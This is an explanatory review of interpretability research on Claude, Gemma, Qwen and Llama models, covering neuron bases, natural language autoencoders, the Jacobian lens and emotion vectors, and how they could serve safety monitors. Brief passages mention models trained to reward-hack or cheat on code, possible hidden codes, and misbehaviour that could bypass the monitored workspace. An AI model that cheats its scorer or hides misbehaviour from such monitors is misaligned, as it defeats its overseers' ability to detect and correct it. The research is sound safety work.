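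$$\mathbf{x} \rightarrow \mathbf{x} + a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here *a* is the neuron's activity. No matter what makes it fire, the neuron can only add some amount of **w**, or subtract some if *a* is negative.

Their example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the prompts that activate it, the neuron combines hacking with the Bible, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name John. But it has the same effect on the output in both cases, pushing the model towards the token "John". (Its activity is negative here, so the vector for "John" is −**w**.)

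Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read the outputs of many neurons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

They also addressed two other objections to using neurons as the unit. The first is that each layer might use its own code, which would make neurons from different layers impossible to compare. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. The second is that the model spreads facts over many neurons. They did usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. An auditor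 could therefore read how the model recalls a fact, though a class for that fact would have to include many neurons.

Even with the new measure, a monitor for password cracking that relied on the John neuron would also flag conversations about Bible study. The finding supports using neurons to classify what the model is about to express more strongly than it supports using them to classify what a conversation is about.

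Goodfire, an interpretability company, reached similar conclusions in a different way. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague had found a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the model was storing the car there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. The model's last layer had also seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, but after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of its neurons were easy to interpret.

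Cammarata thinks most of the remaining odd combinations arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the combination might seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the finished neuron. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

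In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly mattered most.

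The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with activity simulated from the description, they repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture strong activations, but random text is an easy comparison. It would be harder to distinguish a neuron for password cracking from one for passwords in general.

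### What defenders of dictionaries can reply

Some of the disagreement is about how many neurons matter at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and counting the neurons each model had to keep. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once inneratom-ai included a group of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched.

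The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet described one layer's residual stream with fewer than 300 active latents. This comparison favors the dictionaries, because their latents left out up to 35% of the variance, and the GPT-4 result shows how much worse a model can perform when reconstructions replace its activations. Still, a dictionary gives a person a much shorter list of what is active on a single token.

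Superposition would still be possible if every neuron had a single meaning. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream with only a few thousand entries, so their output vectors have to overlap there. The attention layers write to the same stream, and classifying only neurons misses what attention adds. A dictionary trained on the residual stream covers both sources.

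The choice of test texts could matter most for safety. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron may function differently on a prompt designed to break the model than on ordinary web text. Weak activations raise a similar worry, since a small average rise in loss could hide a large change in rare behaviour.

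*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons chosen for their triggers and outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore a good starting point when no labels or dictionary are available, but a probe is usually the better detector for a known kind of harm.

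### Describing a whole activation in words

Neurons, directions and latents all split an activation into parts that someone then has to name. A natural language autoencoder, the method used in the rabbit-and-mouse experiment, describes the activation as a whole. It has a verbalizer, which writes the description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both from copies of the model they want to study.

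The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers replace the usual input vector for a token with the activation **h**, scaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that **h** came from. It reads *z* without seeing **h** or the original text, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into a guess at **h**. Training tries to make the guess accurate:

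$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The idea is that if a reader can rebuild the activation from a description alone, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

Untrained copies don't work because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

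After that, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns from the difference between its guess and the true activation. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. By the end, the pairs explained 60–80% of the variance. At 70%, the remaining squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

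The reconstruction goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The warm start prevents this, together with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point. To look for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

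Invented details are a more persistent problem. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so longer training may not fix it. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

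The method also requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation requires generating about 5 million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer conversations impractical.

### What free text gives up

A latent is the same unit at every token, so researchers can count how often it is active, set a threshold on its strength, and remove it to see what changes. With free text, the verbalizer might produce "safety evaluation" at one token and "artificial scenario" at another. Someone then has to decide whether the two belong in the same class, and the rule they use defines the class. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to sort descriptions by whether they showed awareness of being tested, and found it hard to separate references to a test from remarks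 about a task's format.

Free-text descriptions have no natural measure of how strongly a concept is represented. The share of descriptions that mention a concept doesn't necessarily match its strength, and a concept that none of them mention may have been less useful for reconstruction than other details. The verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor. And because it is a capable language model, it might infer something from the activation that the original model never worked out. A probe or an SAE is less able to do this because its calculation is much simpler.

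Free text can express a concept that has no latent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. A dictionary trained on generic text had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting the scoring system, which the free-text descriptions did mention.

An auditor building a taxonomy could therefore use free-text descriptions to discover a possible class, then define it with a unit that takes less compute to run. For instance, if descriptions keep mentioning a suspicion that the user is lying, the auditor could collect conversations in which users do and don't lie, fit a direction, and check it on new conversations. The auditor can apply that direction to every token and count its errors. It may still miss part of what the descriptions captured, so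 the auditor should compare the two on the same conversations before discarding the text.

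## Choosing the principle that divides the classes

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they need a rule for sorting units into classes, and different rules sort the same units differently. Most catalogues sort by content, meaning what a unit represents. An auditor can use these classes to check whether the model represents a subject at some point in a conversation. Content is also the easiest rule to apply, because a person can read the texts on which a unit is active and name the common theme. But a class called "deception" built this way can mix lying with mere knowledge of lies, as Templeton and colleagues warned.

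Sorting states by function, meaning what each one does in the computation, can separate the two. The auditor learns which states she would have to change to get a different answer and which ones the model could report if asked. This takes more work because she usually has to intervene on the model to determine what a state does.

Another way to classify representations is by whose state they describe. If "panic" is active in a medical chatbot, a safety analyst needs to know whether the panic belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story, and a model can use the same direction for all three. Sorting by when the model learned a state helps a developer find the stage of training that produced a bad habit. Sorting by harm, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet, helps a monitoring team decide what to set alarms for. These classes depend on someone's list of harms,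 so revising the list can change them even if the model stays the same.

The table sorts four representations from the July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on the Jacobian lens. They are:

- a latent that is active on the variable of a loop that counts down in computer code
- the direction for "edly" in a model's last layers, as it copies the word "crookedly"
- the direction for "dangerous", as a model reads that a user has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol
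- the direction for "fake", as a model that researchers trained to cheat on coding tasks begins an ordinary coding answer

| Representation | Content | Function | Whose state | When learned | Linked harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop variable | Code | Bookkeeping | Nobody's | Not tested | None |
| "edly" | Part of a word | Producing the next token | Nobody's | Not tested | None |
| "dangerous" | Drug safety | Available for report and reasoning | The assistant's view of the user's situation | Active this early only after post-training | Overdose |
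| "fake" | Deception | Available for report and reasoning | Probably the assistant's | During training on documents about cheating | Dishonest code |

Sorting by function puts "dangerous" and "fake" in the same class, although the first is reassuring and the second is a reason to investigate. Harm and ownership don't apply to the loop variable or "edly", and they probably don't apply to most of a large dictionary. Sorting by training stage requires deciding whether to date a concept or a particular use of it, because the base model also activated words like "dangerous", but only once it began its answer.

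A monitor for deception would need several principles at once. It would use harm to choose deception as its subject, ownership to exclude lies told by fictional characters, and function to exclude states that merely register deception as a topic. Function is usually the hardest of these to establish. Gurnee and colleagues tested one functional division in unusual detail, between the representations a model is poised to put into words and everything else it computes.

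### The Jacobian lens

The lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. Let *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t*, and let *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> be the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the second vector per tiny change in each entry of the first. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

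$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the vector, *W<sub>U</sub>* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by probability.

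The average matters because a direction's effect in a single prompt depends on both the concept it stands for and how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose a direction stands for spiders. In a question about how many legs the animal has, a nudge along this direction might raise the score of "eight" by 3 and of "spider" by 1. It might raise "spider" by 3 in a text about webs and by 2 in one about phobias, without affecting "eight" in either. The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "eight". The average increase over all three is 2 for "spider" and 1 for "eight", and over a thousand varied prompts the effect on "eight" would nearly vanish.

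Two older methods also turn middle-layer activations into words. The logit lens applies the final step directly, as if all layers used the same code, and tends to produce fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a linear map that predicts the model's output, so it often shows the answer in place of the steps leading to it. On a question about the colour of a planet, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. (Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth.)

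### Defining the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of them could produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to activations that combine a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights.

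For example, a toy model might have two-entry activations and three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If only one vector is allowed at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The J-space component of the activation (3, 1) is the nearest point on any ray, (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1).

The J-space component accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length in the toy model, but it never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments. The researchers then tested whether this small component has five properties that neuroscientists associate with consciously accessible information. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

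### Five properties

For the first property, verbal report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and when they replaced its vector with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence on its own, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. A better test used concept vectors obtained without the lens, from the model's activations on prompts such as "Tell me about lightning". The researchers split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. The J-space component accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

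In a test of deliberate control, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the readout, though the model wrote only the copied sentence. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". The control is less impressive than these examples suggest, because mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about a concept left the concept about as present as merely mentioning it did, while calling it irrelevant to the task made it clearly less present.

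A further experiment gives better evidence that instructions affect the J-space in particular. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, the score for "python" rose by several standard deviations. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded to the instruction, though it did respond to actual Python code.

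The evidence for internal reasoning is stronger. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model has to identify the spider without naming it. Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the substituted concept's answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

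Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the first swap worked only because the "spider" vector already contains some of "8", both swaps should have started working at the same depth. The researchers also repeated the comparison of components on 90 questions, this time with probes for the unspoken concept. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space readings at their original values, so most of its effect passed through the J-space at later layers.

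The researchers tested flexible reuse by making the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts. With "China" in place of "France", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none, a difference that a single success rate for the J-space would hide. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the vectors for number tokens don't match how it represents those numbers.

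Selectivity is the most useful property for a taxonomy because it concerns what the J-space doesn't do. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the vector for each passage's language with another language's vector. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which is disrupted by the swap.

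"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whether or not the swap mattered. So even when a monitor detects a concept in the J-space, that concept may not be driving what the model is writing at that moment.

Information can also enter the J-space when a task calls for it. To break lines at a consistent width, the model has to track their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did so. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but the same change had no effect on where the model broke its lines. Line length can therefore be inside the J-space in one task and outside it in another, so a functional taxonomy has to classify a representation by the task as well as the concept.

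### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space to see how much depends on it overall. At each token, across a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. Without this exception, the test would partly have measured whether the model could still output particular words.

Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and could still classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that required several steps of reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its scores for summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out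 its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the results are mixed. Multiple-choice knowledge questions were unaffected, but the model's score fell well below Haiku's on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the fact itself. Recognising a fact and retrieving it may depend on the J-space to different degrees.

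Suppression also made the model's descriptions of experience flatter and more mechanical, though still coherent. This happened both when it was asked to narrate its stream of consciousness and when it described someone waiting for bad news, so the effect isn't specific to the model's descriptions of itself.

### Early, middle and late layers

The J-space has these properties only in the middle of the network. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the token the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call these three ranges of layers the sensory, workspace and motor bands.

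The early boundary could be an artefact of the lens, which might fail to read the early layers. To check, the researchers used a measurement that doesn't depend on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something does change at that depth, though the early layers might still contain reportable information that the lens can't read.

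The vector for a word can also have different functions at different layers within the middle band. The researchers gave the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name that country in one task and a different country in another. Removing the "France" vector at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing the vector at layers 38–54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. An entry in a functional taxonomy should therefore specify the layers as well as the word.

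Gurnee and colleagues also sorted the latents of a sparse autoencoder with these distinctions. They scored each latent by how sharply its direction singled out a few words in the lens. A latent for numeric limits scored 20.9, and the loop-variable latent in the table scored 0.3. Some high-scoring latents simply trigger the next word, so the researchers classed a latent as motor if, when it was most active, the actual next token was among its top ten words more than 10% of the time. With motor latents excluded, at most about 15% of the dictionary belonged to the J-space at any layer. Anyone with the dictionary and the lens can apply the rule, but the 10% threshold is a choice, and a latent could combine states from inside and outside the J-space.

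### What the lens misses

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and an auditor who searches the readouts for the full word will find nothing. The researchers built an extension, the template lens, from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It can read and swap words of more than one token, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

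The readout is also an unordered list, so one that contains "user", "assistant" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom. The lens alone therefore can't sort representations by whose state they describe. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readouts and that they drew the boundary between the workspace and motor bands after looking at the data. They can't predict which new tasks will need the J-space, and they don't know how information gets into it.

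The most important concession for safety is about habits. If breaking lines at the right width can bypass the J-space, a well-practised form of misbehaviour might too, so an empty readout is not evidence that a model is behaving well.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, includes a partly successful outside replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two junior researchers built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the effect on verbal report weakly and the effect of instructions moderately well. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so they couldn't rule out that the two vectors overlap in Qwen. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed,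 which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. He finds the case for some kind of internal working memory persuasive, but expects the lens to be more useful to auditors for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

### How far the comparison with the brain holds

The five properties come from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processors working largely in isolation. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's neuronal version, discussed the experiments with Anthropic while the work was under way.

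Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find close parallels between the functions of the J-space and those of a conscious global workspace. The J-space's contents are reportable, limited in number and usable for many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. They write that an experiment like the language swap "remains a dream for neuroscientists", who can't exchange one conscious content for another in a human brain.

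Two parallels were less certain at first, and new experiments strengthened both. In the brain, information enters the workspace in an all-or-nothing way called ignition. The first draft of the paper had no evidence of this in the model, but the experiment with blended countries later showed something similar. The J-space also seemed too large, with about 25 active vectors compared with the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But many of those vectors represented aspects of the same idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

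Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to have dedicated neurons with long-range connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the model's other computations. Brain activity circulates through loops that can sustain a thought without new input, but a transformer processes each token in one direction through its layers, although it can partly make up for this by reading its own output. A transformer can look up any earlier token, has no body, and doesn't store a conversation in its weights. For these reasons, Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a continuous sense of self.

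They also suggested a test based on conditioning. People can learn to associate two overlapping events without awareness, but they need awareness when a second or two separates the events. The equivalent for Claude is a list of words in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

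The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he argues that the paper drops most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally go with being reportable. This is a fair point about the theory's separate processors, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found. It explains the swaps less convincingly, since a direction chosen for its effect on words could have left the number of legs in the model's answer unchanged.

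A taxonomy must specify what unites the class, even if the comparison with the brain doesn't hold. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, writing in the same collection as Nanda, distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network. They consider the evidence strong for a set but suggestive and inconclusive for a stream. In one experiment, researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best relay J-lens vectors between tokens. The rate at which the model reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads had no such effect. But the researchers chose those heads by their average performance, and Butlin and colleagues point out that each might carry only part of the J-space. If so, a successful test on the vector for "fake" would provide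 little evidence about the one for "leverage", and an auditor would have to test both.

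## Building classes from a list of concepts: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Jacobian lens takes its candidates from the model's vocabulary, with one direction per token. Researchers can also start from a list of familiar concepts and look for a direction for each one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They chose emotions because a model has to anticipate what an angry customer or a desperate character will do next in order to predict human writing. If the model still draws on what it learned about desperate people when it acts as an assistant, that would be relevant to safety.

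### From a word to a vector

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, giving 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. Every emotion had the same topics, so differences between emotions shouldn't come from the topic. The researchers also told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations and dialogue.

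The researchers then ran the stories back through the model. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear, and then over all the stories for one emotion. This gives a mean activation **m**<sub>e</sub> for each emotion *e*. Two subtractions turn it into an emotion vector:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \mathbf{m}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mathbf{m}_{e'}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_e \rightarrow \mathbf{v}_e - \sum_k (\mathbf{v}_e\cdot\mathbf{u}_k)\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

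The first subtraction removes the average over all emotions, and with it whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The second removes directions **u**<sub>k</sub> along which activations vary even in text without emotion. To find these directions, the researchers collected activations on neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the mutually perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They removed enough components to account for half the variance.

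Suppose joy and fear are the only two emotions on the list, with mean activations (4, 3, 1) and (4, −1, 3). Subtracting the overall mean, (4, 1, 2), leaves (0, 2, −1) for joy and (0, −2, 1) for fear. This removes the 4 that both kinds of story share. If neutral text varies mainly along (0, 0, 1), the second step sets the third entry to zero, and the final vectors are (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0).

Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. On a large collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. A more controlled test changed only one number in the prompt, the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Since only the number changed, the vectors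 must have responded to what it meant.

The vectors are better at identifying relevant passages than particular words. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, with newly generated stories of the same design. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the token with the strongest activation in ordinary documents was a numeral, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. Among the top documents, 148 contained the emotion word, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so a monitor built on these vectors should average over a passage instead of reacting to a single token.

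### Ten clusters and two axes

To group the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues used k-means clustering. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. With ten centres, it produced these clusters, which Sonnet 4.5 named:

| Cluster | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy | 20 | happy, excited, optimistic |
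| Peaceful Contentment | 9 | calm, patient, safe |
| Compassionate Gratitude | 15 | loving, hopeful, relieved |
| Competitive Pride | 9 | proud, greedy, vindictive |
| Playful Amusement | 2 | playful, amused |
| Depleted Disengagement | 15 | bored, tired, depressed |
| Vigilant Suspicion | 3 | paranoid, suspicious, vigilant |
| Hostile Anger | 25 | furious, resentful, stubborn |
| Fear and Overwhelm | 41 | terrified, nervous, amazed |
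| Despair and Shame | 32 | desperate, sad, nostalgic |

Most of the clusters match intuition, though it is odd that "amazed" and "terrified" share one. The boundaries are less firm than they look in the table, because the researchers chose the number ten and k-means can give different answers from different random starts. Hollowell ran it 50 times on Gemma's vectors and compared the runs using a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Pairs of runs scored 0.69 on average. Gemma's clusters scored 0.66 on average against Claude's, so the Gemma runs agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with Claude's clusters. The core members of the joy, anger and fear clusters were the most stable.

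Sofroniew and colleagues also computed principal components of the emotion vectors themselves. The first component explains 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Psychologists call this dimension valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. For the 45 words that also appear in a 1977 study of human ratings, positions on this axis correlated with the human ratings at r = 0.81. The second component explains 15% of the variance and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. It correlated with human ratings of arousal, or intensity, at r = 0.66. Together, the two components leave almost 60% of the variance unexplained, so they summarise the vectors only roughly.

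This resemblance to human psychology is weaker evidence than it may appear. Sofroniew and colleagues call it unsurprising, because they expect much simpler language-processing methods to find similar structure. Hollowell checked this by averaging Gemma's fixed input vectors for the words in the stories, before any layer had processed them. The first axis already correlated with human valence at 0.48, compared with 0.72 two thirds of the way through the model. The correlation with arousal rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so the layers do seem to build most of that axis. But the arousal axis appeared reliably only in later layers and with the full list of words, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

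*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that emotion representations are organised by valence and arousal. It describes separate work in which steering Llama and Qwen models along these two axes shifted the emotional tone of their text, which is better evidence that a model can use the axes.

### Whose emotion the model represents

For a conversation between a user and an assistant, the obvious classes are the user's emotions and the assistant's emotions, and early results seemed to fit this division. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's mood differed from the mood of a suitable reply. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to their activity at the last token before the reply (r = 0.11). Activity at that last token also predicted the reply's emotional tone better than activity at the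 end of the user's message (r = 0.87 against 0.59).

These results don't show whether the model has separate vectors for the two characters or reuses one set. To find out, the researchers generated dialogues with a randomly assigned emotion for each character. They computed vectors for each character's emotion during that character's own turns and during the other's turns, which gave four sets. If the model sorted emotions by character, the vector for the user's anger would look the same no matter who was speaking.

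The experiment supports the classes "present speaker's emotion" and "other speaker's emotion" rather than "user's emotion" and "assistant's emotion". The vector for the user's anger during the user's turns closely matched the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. The two sets of vectors for whoever wasn't speaking also matched each other, while the vectors for the present speaker and the other speaker were nearly at right angles. Replacing the user and assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same division. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that the model also has assistant-specific vectors that their method missed.

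Vectors in the second class seem to combine what the other speaker feels with how the present speaker might react, so "the other speaker is angry" is an incomplete name for one of them. When the researchers steered the model with this anger vector after a plain greeting, the model apologised. Steering with the vector for the other speaker's fear produced reassurance. The present-speaker vectors most similar to the other speaker's anger were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile".

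A monitor for desperation in the assistant would have to track whose turn it is as well as the vector's activation, and even that would not be enough. The "guilty" vector was strongly active while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had developed its own goals. In another conversation, a user announced a plan to commit suicide, and the "desperate" vector was extremely active as the model urged the user to contact a crisis line. A monitor that relied on this vector would flag that reply, even though it is what a developer wants.

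### A lasting state that failed outside its own data

The story-based vectors mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so they don't capture a lasting mood, such as sadness that persists while a person talks about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a separate representation of a speaker's underlying state. They generated text in which a preamble stated how a character felt, and the character then expressed the emotion, hid it or spoke about something unrelated. They trained a single probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt, a task where chance accuracy is 6.7%.

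| What the character did | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hid it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussed a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discussed someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

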